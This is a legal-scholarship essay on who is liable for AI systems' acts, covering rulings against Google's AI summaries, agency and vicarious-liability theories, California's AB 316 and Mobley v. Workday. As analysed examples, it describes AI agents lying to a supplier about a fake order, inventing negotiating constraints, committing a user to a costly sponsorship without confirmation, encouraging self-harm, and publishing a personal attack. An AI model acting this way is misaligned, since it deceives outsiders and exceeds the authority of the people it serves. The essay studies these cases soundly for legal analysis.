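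Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the court's theory of liability unusual. That theory may not survive an appeal, which Google was planning as of mid-June (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). But another German court, the regional court in Aachen, has also ruled against Google, issuing an interim injunction over AI Mode, a part of Google Search in which an AI writes longer answers (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). AI Mode had attributed another professor's suspension and criminal conviction to a doctor. He reported the error the day he learned of it, but Google declined to act.

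### Contracts made by software

Attributing an AI system's acts to the business that uses it is older and less controversial in contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without a person reviewing them. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the necessary intent lies in the business's decision to use the system for transactions. The business's conduct is judged by how it looks to the other party, and nobody has to show that the software intended anything.

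The related doctrine of apparent authority binds a principal that leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent is authorized to act for it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cautions that software is not a legal agent just because it behaves like one. But apparent authority depends on what the principal led the outsider to believe, so courts could fairly easily apply the same reasoning to software.

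If the retailer's purchasing agent had ordered the 20,000 lamps instead of announcing a future order, the supplier could probably have enforced the contract, because the retailer had given the agent an email account and let it buy from this supplier before. But if the retailer had told its suppliers that an employee must sign any order above $50,000, the supplier could not reasonably have relied on the agent alone. The rule therefore gives the retailer a reason to set limits and tell its suppliers about them.

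Claims that depend on what someone knew are harder. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), discussed in Solicitors Journal, automated software had traded at about 250 times the market rate after a system failure. Most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal decided whether a mistake undid the contracts by looking at the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but no programmer wrote the purchasing agent's lie about the lamps. Attributing the email to the retailer would therefore not establish the knowledge that deceit requires.

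### The "phantom agent"

Gervais and Nay, a law professor and a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, call AI systems "phantom agents" because the systems act in the world but cannot be legally responsible. In their view, courts have always inferred intent from conduct and already impute it to companies, which have no minds. A court could likewise infer intent from an AI system's conduct and hold the business responsible, without treating the system as a person.

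Under agency law, a principal that gives a human agent broad discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to a business that tells an AI agent to "negotiate the best available terms". Defendants may argue that they are less responsible for a system's conduct the more independently it acts, but Gervais and Nay argue that this would let every company use the system's autonomy as an excuse.

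They also ran experiments to show that such behaviour has a pattern. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. In another test, an agent had to build a server while the researchers introduced missing files, permission errors and other faults. It sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never substituted a different goal. The negotiations are more useful for the lamp case because they make it harder for a retailer to call a made-up order unforeseeable, though they don't show how common such lies are in real trade.

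Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how independently it acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design invites reliance, how opaque it is, and where the business uses it. If a company controls a system but can't explain what it did, they would let courts draw conclusions against the company, which would reward companies for keeping good logs. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, point out that the factors are not yet a recognised legal test. The factors also do little to establish whose intention the conduct represents. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each company controls, which leaves the lamp supplier's question about who pays largely unanswered.

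### California's Assembly Bill 316

California has written part of this argument into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some developers had attempted this defence. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, presented it as a way to ensure accountability after chatbots had coaxed children into self-harm (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

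The law still allows other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Lee and colleagues therefore call it narrow and stress that it does not create strict liability. In practice, a permitted defence may have much the same effect as the banned one. A developer can't argue that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that no careful company could have foreseen what the model did. If the jury agrees, a negligence claim will usually fail.

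Harder problems arise when several companies' systems work together. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a coordinating agent from one company that passes part of a task to a second company's agent, which then calls on an agent from a third. No person chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. She objects that the law does not specify which company loses the autonomy defence. The law's wording suggests that all of them do, if each developed, modified or used a system that allegedly caused the harm. Her concern about proof is more serious, because without a record of what passed between the agents, the victim may be unable to show whose system went wrong.

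Srinivasan wants regulators to require logs at every handover and an identity for each agent that can be traced to its developer. Legislators would also have to specify how to divide liability. One of her options is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless that developer can prove otherwise, which would give it a strong reason to keep the logs.

Attributing what an AI system says and does to its deployer removes some of the need to trace which system was responsible. If a retailer's AI purchasing agent sends a supplier a false email, the email is treated as the retailer's, however many systems helped write it.

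### Who gains a reason to take care

A deployer that is liable for what its AI system says and does has a reason to supervise, restrict or withdraw it. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, warns that if businesses could disown an AI system's mistakes but not an employee's, they would replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI partly to escape liability. He thinks the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands. From an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year, he estimates 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That figure assumes every search produces a summary. He accepts that most errors are harmless, but even a small harmful fraction would create many potential claims.

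Small losses put much less pressure on a business to fix its system, because few people sue over them. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 100 customers a year and each loses $650, for a total of $65,000. If only ten claim, the airline pays $6,500 and has no financial reason to spend $10,000 fixing the chatbot. People whose reputations suffer may not know they have a claim. The doctor in the Aachen case found out about the false answer only because a colleague told him.

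The details of a ruling also affect which precautions a company takes. The Munich court left open whether Google had to check a summary before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not compared the text with its sources. If the duty to check starts only with a complaint, a company's cheapest response may be to handle complaints faster rather than make the model more accurate. A company might also rely on disclaimers. Air Canada invoked its contract terms but never produced them, so *Moffatt* does not settle whether suitable terms would have protected the airline.

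The deployer's liability affects a separate developer only indirectly, when the deployer demands a lower price, negotiates an indemnity or switches suppliers. These responses reward the developer for a safer model only if the deployer knows that the model caused the harm, rather than its own system prompt or an out-of-date policy page, and has a better model to switch to. Otherwise, the deployer will probably do what the deployers did in Case A when there was no bargaining, and pay for human review even though fixing the model would be cheaper.

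This matters less when the deployer can prevent the error on its own. An airline could make its chatbot quote the bereavement policy word for word, whoever trained the model. But if a model tends to merge two people with similar careers into one, a deployer that only rents the model can do little except check its answers or stop using it.

Google did not have this problem because it was both developer and deployer. It owed the duty and could also retrain the model, change how the model used sources, or remove the summaries, and it would keep the savings from choosing the cheapest option. The Munich court relied on this control, reasoning that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. A restaurant-review site that rented a model for its summaries would not have sole control over the model. It would still have chosen to publish the summaries, though, and the people it defamed would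 face the same gap in protection.

The judgment may also offer a basis for a claim against the site's supplier. German law can require someone to stop contributing to another's violation if they contributed knowingly and had the legal power to prevent it. A developer that hosted the model and ignored a complaint might meet both conditions. A developer that had only published the model's weights could much more easily argue that it had no power to stop the site.

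## Treating an AI system as an employee

Attribution makes the false email about the lamps the retailer's own statement, but deceit also requires someone who knew it was false. A human buyer would have known and so would have committed deceit, and *respondeat superior* would have made the retailer pay even if every manager was honest. Several scholars want courts to treat AI systems in much the same way, making businesses pay for their wrongs as they would for an employee's.

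### Control, a tort and the scope of the job

Under section 2.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment. The victim therefore has to show that the wrongdoer was an employee, committed a tort, and did so within the scope of the job.

Under section 7.07, a legal agent is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the job. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* contrasts a shop's clerk with an electrician who fixes its lights. The owner sets the clerk's hours and pay and tells him how to do the job. The electrician sets his own hours and fees, brings his own tools and works as he sees fit. The shop is liable for the clerk's torts but usually not for the electrician's.

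The scope of employment covers work that the employer assigned and any other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The Arizona Supreme Court applied nearly the same test in *Engler v. Gulf Interstate* (2012), which concerned an employee who drove carelessly while on a work trip. Dishonesty alone does not take an employee outside the scope. For example, a shop's buyer who lies to a supplier to get the shop a discount is still acting within it. Using the shop's email account to sell a stolen car would fall outside it, because the buyer does not intend the sale to serve the shop.

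For software, control is the easiest element to satisfy. The retailer can rewrite its purchasing agent's instructions, read every message and switch the agent off at any moment, which is more control than it has over a clerk. But section 7.07 applies only to legal agents, and a legal agent must be a person who agrees to act for the principal. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020), quotes the *Restatement*'s official comment that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. Under the comment, programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", as are animals.

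The second element fails for a related reason. An AI system owes no duties, so it cannot breach one. The third element applies only in part. A court can identify the task the retailer assigned, but the exclusion for independent conduct depends on the employee's intent, and it is disputed whether software intends anything. Under current American law, therefore, *respondeat superior* does not cover the acts of an AI system.

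Powell points out that the comment describes programs "at present", and thinks its drafters had in mind software that follows fixed instructions. He argues that agency law should recognise systems as persons if they can cope with unexpected events. He also describes a workaround by the law professor Shawn Bayern, who suggested setting up a limited liability company with no members and letting software run it. The company would be a legal person, so it could be a legal agent and commit torts. This would supply the missing elements, but it could leave victims worse off. A retailer might hire such a company as an independent contractor, and the lamp supplier would then have a claim against a company with no money.

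English courts use a two-stage test for vicarious liability, which the UK Supreme Court restated in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). A court first asks whether the defendant employed the wrongdoer or had a relationship with them akin to employment. It then asks whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer was authorised to do that it can fairly count as done in the course of that work. The first stage can cover people with no employment contract, such as the religious elder in *BXB*. It still assumes that the wrongdoer is a person, which is consistent with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system's acts as such.

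### The case for the analogy

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for extending the rule anyway. She regards AI systems as instruments that people create and use for their own benefit. Using them exposes others to risks they can do little to avoid. An AI system is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay damages, so liability can change behaviour only if a person pays. The person in control, whom Lior calls the principal, is best placed to prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the system. She concludes that the principal should pay without proof of fault.

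Lior borrows law professor Jack Balkin's example of a rabbi who brings a golem to life and has to pay for the damage it does. She also considers the rival comparisons with products, animals and "electronic persons", and concludes that each still requires someone to find the human in control. She has kept to this position. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) counts *respondeat superior* among the doctrines that AI has not displaced, and on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lior (2025) return to the case for using agency law.

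Most of these premises fit the lamp case, but it is doubtful that a single principal is best placed to prevent the harm. In Case A, each deployer controlled its own system, but the developer could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The argument also supports a broader rule than *respondeat superior*, under which an employer pays only for an employee's torts. A courier firm, for example, owes nothing when its driver hits a cyclist despite driving carefully. If courts dropped the tort requirement for AI, a deployer would pay even for accidents that a careful human worker would also have caused.

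*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) calls an algorithm "employed" when a corporation has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for the algorithm's harms as if it were a human employee, in both criminal and civil cases. The definition depends on how the business uses the system rather than on personhood or consent, which software lacks. But a court would still have to decide what counts as a tort by an algorithm. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria that any such scheme should meet, including good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most available schemes fail them.

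*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) offers a way to supply the missing tort. It accepts that AI programs have no intentions. If liability required intent, a business could escape it by handing the work to a program, and the paper argues that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI system. *Tort Law and AI* (Lim and Morgan, 2024) defends a similar principle, that tort law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that is as risky as the old way of working.

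Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires proof that a human acted knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. They argue that the law takes people's states of mind into account to protect their freedom. For example, a speaker who could be sued for every honest mistake might keep quiet, so American law requires a public figure suing for defamation to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect and does not keep quiet out of fear.

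In the lamp case, the ordering system contained no order for 20,000 lamps, and anyone could foresee that the supplier would buy materials to fill one. A court could presume from these facts that the purchasing agent intended to mislead, and make the retailer pay as it would if a human buyer had lied. But the proposal's two halves, the presumption about intent and the test of reasonable conduct, can lead to different results. A retailer that took every reasonable precaution would be liable under the first but not the second. Only the first result fits the principle that replacing a human with a machine should not reduce liability.

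When they turn to defamation, Ayres and Balkin drop the comparison with a worker and compare a language model with a badly designed product. They don't think a court should compare it with a careless journalist, because a model does not research a story and check its sources. They would give each company in the supply chain a duty that fits its part in making the model.

### Negligent selection and supervision

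Kolt uses agency law as a model for new rules and does not apply it directly to software. He warns that applying it directly would backfire, because an operator could reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less. Arlen and MacLeod give a similar warning about contractors. Kolt also cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that the comparison with agency presumes that the AI system itself is responsible for something.

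Section 7.05 of the *Restatement* avoids both problems by making a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Courts would not have to decide whether software can commit a tort, because the company would be liable for its own negligence.

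The retailer would have to explain why it chose this purchasing agent and whether anyone read the agent's emails. If the agent had invented an order before, the retailer would have to explain why it kept using the agent. Questions about training would go to the developer, since training is mostly its work. A disadvantage of this approach is that the supplier has to prove carelessness, which *respondeat superior* would not require. The approach also does not by itself create a duty on the developer to protect a stranger from purely financial loss.

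Kolt has doubts about some of the details, because Section 7.05 reaches only foreseeable harm and AI agents often act unpredictably. According to Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI*, Lior answers this by describing the harm more generally, since alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when a particular failure is not. That seems right for the lamp email, because a retailer that tells software to bargain hard can expect it to bluff, even though nobody could have predicted the figure of 20,000.

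Another rule of agency law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard. Kolt worries that if courts applied it to AI, a specialised purchasing agent would face a stricter standard than a general-purpose model doing the same job. Large developers might then stop building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies with weaker safety work. Those companies have less money and are more likely to be unable to pay damages, so the stricter standard might have the least effect on the companies whose safety work is weakest.

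Supervising software also differs from supervising people. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl object to governing AI agents through incentives and penalties designed for humans. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for technical ways to avoid them. For example, the API through which an AI agent reaches other companies' systems can limit what the agent can do. A retailer's ordering system could reject any order above $50,000, which is more reliable than any instruction to a clerk. But a spending limit would not have stopped the lie about the lamps, because an email account accepts any text. To stop that, the retailer needs a person or another program to read the messages.

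### Which company would be the employer

A human employee usually has one employer, whose identity is rarely in dispute. An AI agent could have more than one company as its employer under either Lior's test of control or Diamantis's test of control and benefit.

The retailer is the natural candidate for employer because it assigned the work, could change the instructions and would have kept the discount. The lie was a means of getting that discount, so it served the retailer's purpose and falls within section 7.07. The retailer would owe the supplier $180,000, which would give it a reason to have a human employee approve any message about future orders and to give the agent a less demanding target. The developer would have no reason to retrain the model unless the retailer passed some of the cost back to it.

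Treating the developer as the employer is harder because it never assigned this job and did not benefit from the discount. In one sense it controls how the work is done better than the retailer does, since its training shaped how the model negotiates and, if it hosts the model, it can correct the model or cut off the customer. But a court would still have to hold that the developer's purpose was to earn fees by renting out the model and that everything the model did for a paying customer served that purpose. The developer would then employ a worker with thousands of simultaneous jobs, most of which it knew nothing about. It would have a strong reason to train the model not to deceive, but a retailer that owed nothing could set whatever targets it liked. The theory also fails for downloaded weights, because the developer no longer controls the copy.

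The integrator falls between the developer and the deployer. It wrote the system prompt and chose the tools, so it had more control over this job than the developer did, but it also earned a fee rather than the discount.

Both companies could be employers at once. The American Law Institute's text allows two or more principals to appoint the same agent for the same transaction, though the retailer and the developer did not jointly appoint anyone. It also provides for subagents, whom an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. The developer would then be the retailer's legal agent and the model would be the developer's subagent, but this depends on the legal relationship between an AI supplier and its customer, which would have to be decided first. English law has a more direct precedent. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate flooded a factory while two companies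 were both entitled to direct his work, and the Court of Appeal held both vicariously liable.

Shared liability would let the lamp supplier recover even if one company were insolvent. But if the companies split the damages equally, each would owe only $90,000 for an email like this one. As in Case B, that may be too little for either to take a precaution that would be worth taking to avoid a $180,000 loss. Kolt would set control aside here and ask who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. Those questions fit the economics of the problem better, but they have little to do with employment.

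### Frolic and detour

Courts have long distinguished between a detour, which is a minor deviation from an employee's work, and a frolic, in which the employee temporarily leaves his employment. If a courier driver leaves his route to buy a coffee and hits a parked car, he is on a detour, and the firm is usually still vicariously liable. If he drives to the coast for the afternoon to see friends, he is on a frolic, and the firm is not vicariously liable.

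Yao applies this distinction to AI agents that replace the goal they were given with one that no person approved, which he calls autonomous drift. In one example, which draws on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI, a companion chatbot gradually moves from ordinary conversation to encouraging self-harm, although the user never asked for this. Yao calls this a "computational frolic". In his view, the user's liability ends and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design, because it built a system that could drift without having to check back with a person.

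Yao offers a rule for telling drift from an ordinary mistake, which a court would apply to the log of the interaction:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the system's declared abilities and the permissions it had received?
- Did the system take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

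The harmful step counts as a frolic if no such chain connects it to the goal. If there is a chain but the method was unauthorised, Yao compares the AI agent to an independent contractor, because the user chose the result but left the method to the software. His example is a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a way to reach his goal, so it was not a frolic. Yao would place responsibility first on the companies that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The user would share it only if he had knowingly given the agent broad authority to pay or to make contracts.

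The lamp email gets the same classification. The retailer wanted cheap stock, and the agent lied to get it. The agent had permission to send email but did not ask before making a serious claim to an outsider. The retailer would therefore not automatically pay under Yao's scheme, but it would pay the full $180,000 under Diamantis's.

Kolt's objection about control applies to Yao's result. A retailer that types "get the best price" and checks nothing resembles a contractor's customer, while one that writes ten pages of negotiating rules and reads the drafts resembles an employer, so the careless retailer would be better protected from liability. Yao's exception for users who knowingly grant broad authority reduces this problem, but it depends on proving what the retailer knew.

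The frolic rule also doesn't settle who pays when an AI system causes harm. A victim can still sue a human employee who goes on a frolic, but an AI system can't be sued, so Yao has to bring in product liability to find someone who will pay. Whether product liability applies depends on whether software is a product and on the kind of harm. It may help the family of someone injured after a chatbot's encouragement, but it would do little for a supplier that lost only money.

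A single incident may also contain both kinds of deviation. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work. Yao treats the assignment as ordinary delegation, the writing of the attack as a move towards drift, and the publication as a failure to ask for confirmation. The operator and the developer would each have reason to dispute when the drift began.

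### Wrongs unrelated to the task

Suppose a user sends an AI agent online to buy party supplies, and along the way it defrauds a stranger in an exchange unrelated to the party. Ramakrishnan thinks that holding the user or the developer vicariously liable would stretch the doctrine badly, because the fraud is not closely related to the shopping. If it were, he accepts that a court might plausibly place it within the scope of the agent's work.

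This is a fair reading of section 7.07, but the reason for the limit is weaker when the worker is software. An employer is not liable for what its driver does on holiday, because the driver's private life is none of the employer's business. An AI agent has no private life, and everything it does during the party errand happens because the user started it and left it running, on accounts the user supplied. A legislature could reasonably treat the whole run as within the scope of the job, except perhaps where a criminal had hijacked the agent with hidden instructions on a web page.

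The objection is much harder to answer when the proposed employer is the developer. The developer did not start the run or choose the accounts, and a rule that made it liable for everything its models did anywhere would make the scope-of-employment limit almost meaningless.

### Whether software can be careless

Ramakrishnan argues that it is easier to say a machine meant to do wrong than to say it was careless. He thinks an AI agent that pursues ends in service of its goals can have the intention that tort law requires, whether or not it is conscious. If an agent hires a hitman, courts can readily recognise an intentional tort. But a model that returns a wrong diagnosis may not have weighed risks in any way that could be called careful or careless.

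One solution, proposed by Diamantis in *Reasonable AI* (2025), is to call an algorithm negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for everyone engaged in the same activity, humans and AI systems together. Suppose human drivers cover 900 million miles a year with four crashes per million miles, and self-driving cars cover 100 million miles with an average of two. The combined rate is 3.8, so a self-driving system with three crashes per million miles passes. If self-driving cars later cover 900 million of those miles and the two rates stay the same, the combined rate falls to 2.2 and the same system fails. Diamantis sees it as one advantage of the test that the standard rises as better systems spread.

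Ramakrishnan thinks comparisons of this kind become circular. If nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, the model's error rate is roughly the profession's error rate, so the model can't fall below the professional standard. Diamantis's combined measure partly avoids this problem. As long as some doctors work without the model, its error rate exceeds the combined rate whenever it does worse than they do. But if those doctors mainly see the most difficult patients, their error rate will be high and a poor model may still pass.

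It is also hard to decide what to compare a general-purpose model with. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs an entire house and malfunctions, burning the house down. No human does quite that job. A court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but it would have to choose between those with the same architecture, those using similar computing power and those doing similar work. It would also have to decide whether to judge the developer's model alone or together with the integrator's software.

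Counting crashes per mile works for cars because miles are easy to count and most people agree on what a crash is. For a purchasing agent, a court could count false statements per email, per order or per dollar spent, and might get a different answer each time. Ramakrishnan's objection therefore holds for general-purpose systems but is weaker for narrow ones. The objection matters little in the lamp case, because the conduct resembles fraud and the supplier does not need to prove that the software was careless.

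A test of the model's behaviour can also miss the developer's carelessness. Ramakrishnan describes a user who becomes seriously ill after the model says a mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, a court might call the model negligent. If it took the answer from a database that the developer had connected to it, the model may have behaved reasonably, even though the developer chose an unreliable database. The victim could also sue the developer for its own negligence, just as a patient can sue a hospital that gives a careful nurse a mislabelled bottle. Ramakrishnan accepts that the two kinds of liability could coexist, but argues that adding vicarious liability would distort the developer's choices.

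### Safeguards inside and outside the model

His example is a model with a powerful ability that criminals could misuse, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. The developer can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it can require customers to prove who they are and give those who pass a version that answers freely. If the developer is vicariously liable for the model's negligence, it has a reason to prefer the first option even when the second prevents at least as much misuse.

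Suppose ten criminals a year still get help from a model with refusal training. Eight of them tell a story that would have fooled a careful person, so the model is careless in only two cases. With identity checks, the model helps only five criminals, but it helps all five despite clear warning signs. Identity checks halve the harm but raise the number of cases in which the developer is vicariously liable from two to five.

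A court might try to avoid this by judging the model and the checks around it as one system. Ramakrishnan considers a similar move in a case with two chatbots. A user's messages to the first suggest a risk of suicide. A week later the second, which has no record of that conversation, gives the user information that makes suicide easier. The second chatbot looks blameless on its own. Treating all of a company's chatbots on one website as a single "agent" would solve that case, but the company's liability would then depend on whether it ran one website or two. Ramakrishnan focuses on whether the company should have noticed the danger and acted on it.

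Full strict liability would remove the distortion. The developer would pay for ten cases under refusal training and five under identity checks, and would choose the checks if the two measures cost about the same. But courts would no longer ask whether the software had behaved like a careful employee, so little of the analogy would remain. Ramakrishnan's objection still applies to any version in which courts ask that question.

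The argument has less force when the deployer is the employer. If an employee of the retailer reads the lamp email and deletes it, the supplier never relies on it, so there is no tort and no damages to pay. A safeguard that prevents the harmful act also prevents vicarious liability for it, wherever the safeguard sits. The distortion arises when a safeguard makes harm rarer but leaves the model's own conduct looking worse in the remaining cases.

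### Fraud and false imprisonment

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one advantage, since it could fill gaps in the developer's duty of care, such as fraud in the lamp case. He compares the developer's position to that of a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and says intelligent-sounding things about the market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money has no claim against the trader. A developer whose model foreseeably defrauds people seems far more blameworthy, but the ordinary rules on financial loss treat the two alike.

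Negligence law also leaves a gap for false imprisonment. Suppose a shop uses an AI system that locks the doors to detain suspected thieves, and it traps a customer who did nothing suspicious, an error the developer never tested for. Most common-law authority recognises no duty to take care against imprisoning someone by accident, so the customer has no negligence claim against the developer for the lost liberty. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot engages them in sexualised conversation may also have no negligence claim, because the duty to avoid causing purely emotional harm is narrow.

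If courts treated such conduct as the model's intentional tort and made the developer pay for it, the victims would have a remedy. The analogy also works best in these cases, since nobody needs to work out how a careful machine would have behaved. But courts would still have to identify the employer. Ramakrishnan would rather extend the developer's own duty of care, partly because other companies may have contributed to the wrong. A testing firm may have been grossly careless in checking whether the model detained innocent people, or a data supplier may have provided the examples that taught it to. Neither could plausibly be the model's employer, so neither would have to pay under a rule based on employment.

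## Treating the AI supplier as an agent or contractor of its customer

A company that supplies an AI system is a legal person, so unlike software, it can agree to act for a customer, owe duties and commit torts. Courts could therefore treat the supplier itself as the customer's legal agent. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood, 2025) raises this possibility for companies that offer AI shopping assistants.

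The effect of treating an AI supplier as its customer's agent depends on which law applies. In ordinary tort law, people are liable for their own torts whether or not they act for someone else, so agency matters mainly because it can add the principal as a defendant. Gabison and Xian note that a careless service provider is liable and its principal may be too. But some statutes impose a duty on the customer and extend it to the customer's agents, and the most closely watched case on AI suppliers depends on such statutes.

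### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells personnel software, including a platform that collects and screens job applications on employers' websites. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform from 2017 on and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. He alleged that Workday's screening tools relied on biased training data and disadvantaged Black, older and disabled applicants.

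The main federal laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that a software vendor is neither, and asked the court to dismiss the case. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* calls such a motion a legal "So what?", because the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every alleged fact were true.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the main claim against Workday continue. Each statute at issue defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and earlier courts had held such agents liable when employers delegated traditional functions such as hiring to them. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it the tasks of rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance.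 It made no difference that software did the sorting. She cited a 1982 case in which a court held a pension administrator liable as an employer's agent over mortality tables that favoured men, without asking how the administrator did its calculations.

Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it screened applicants but did not find them. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to exclude anyone. She let him continue with claims of *disparate impact*, which cover practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, even unintentionally.

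At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knows its tool rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, when the employers using the tool don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless the employers knew. It seemed that nobody would be liable in that case unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

She also explained that a spreadsheet's maker is not an employer's agent when the employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then removes everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider is not an agent either when the employer uses its service to send the rejections.

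In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective for the age claim, which allowed other applicants to be notified of the lawsuit and join it. In March 2026, she held that the age-discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported. In June, she ruled on claims that the plaintiffs, by then four people, had added under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that these claims can proceed because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters.

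Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held an agent directly liable for regulated activities it carried out on an employer's behalf. A supplier therefore can't escape liability under California law just by showing that its customers did nothing wrong.

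On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most people in the collective, and that applicants describe the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

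The last comparison is weak because both groups could contain many disappointed applicants even if rejection rates differed. The argument about individual jobs is stronger, because employers configure the features differently and may rely on them to different degrees. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated, or whether Workday was in fact its customers' agent. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) describes the case as far from a final decision on the merits. The rulings so far concern what the plaintiffs may allege and who may join them. They also rest on discrimination statutes that expressly cover agents, whereas a judge hearing an ordinary negligence or fraud claim has no such wording to apply.

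### Agent liability after Loper Bright

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended courts' deference to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment-discrimination laws, withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools. An executive order in April made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies. Workday argued that a precedent supporting the age claim was no longer valid because it had relied on deference to the commission. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the conventional view is that this argument also applies to the agency theory.

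Chang thinks the conventional wisdom is wrong, because Lin relied on the words "any agent" rather than on the commission's views. Congress did not define "agent", and under *Nationwide Mutual v. Darden* (1992), an undefined common-law term in a federal statute normally keeps its common-law meaning, so courts would turn to the *Restatement*'s definition of agency. Chang thinks this route is more secure because *Loper Bright* requires judges to find a statute's best meaning themselves.

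That much is persuasive, but the *Restatement* also requires an agent to be subject to the principal's control, and an employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or see how they are applied. Chang replies that a right to control is enough even if the employer never uses it, and that an employer has this right because it can end the contract, switch off a feature, audit the results or overrule a rejection. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the supplier makes the decisions and the employer keeps the right to intervene.

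Almost every business can cancel a subscription or ignore its software's recommendations, including the spreadsheet user in Lin's example, so control in this sense does little to distinguish agents from toolmakers. Relying on it also fits poorly with Lin's own reasoning. An earlier case had protected individual supervisors from liability, and she distinguished it partly because nobody alleged that Workday's customers tightly controlled Workday. If customers had that much control, holding Workday liable as well might have been redundant.

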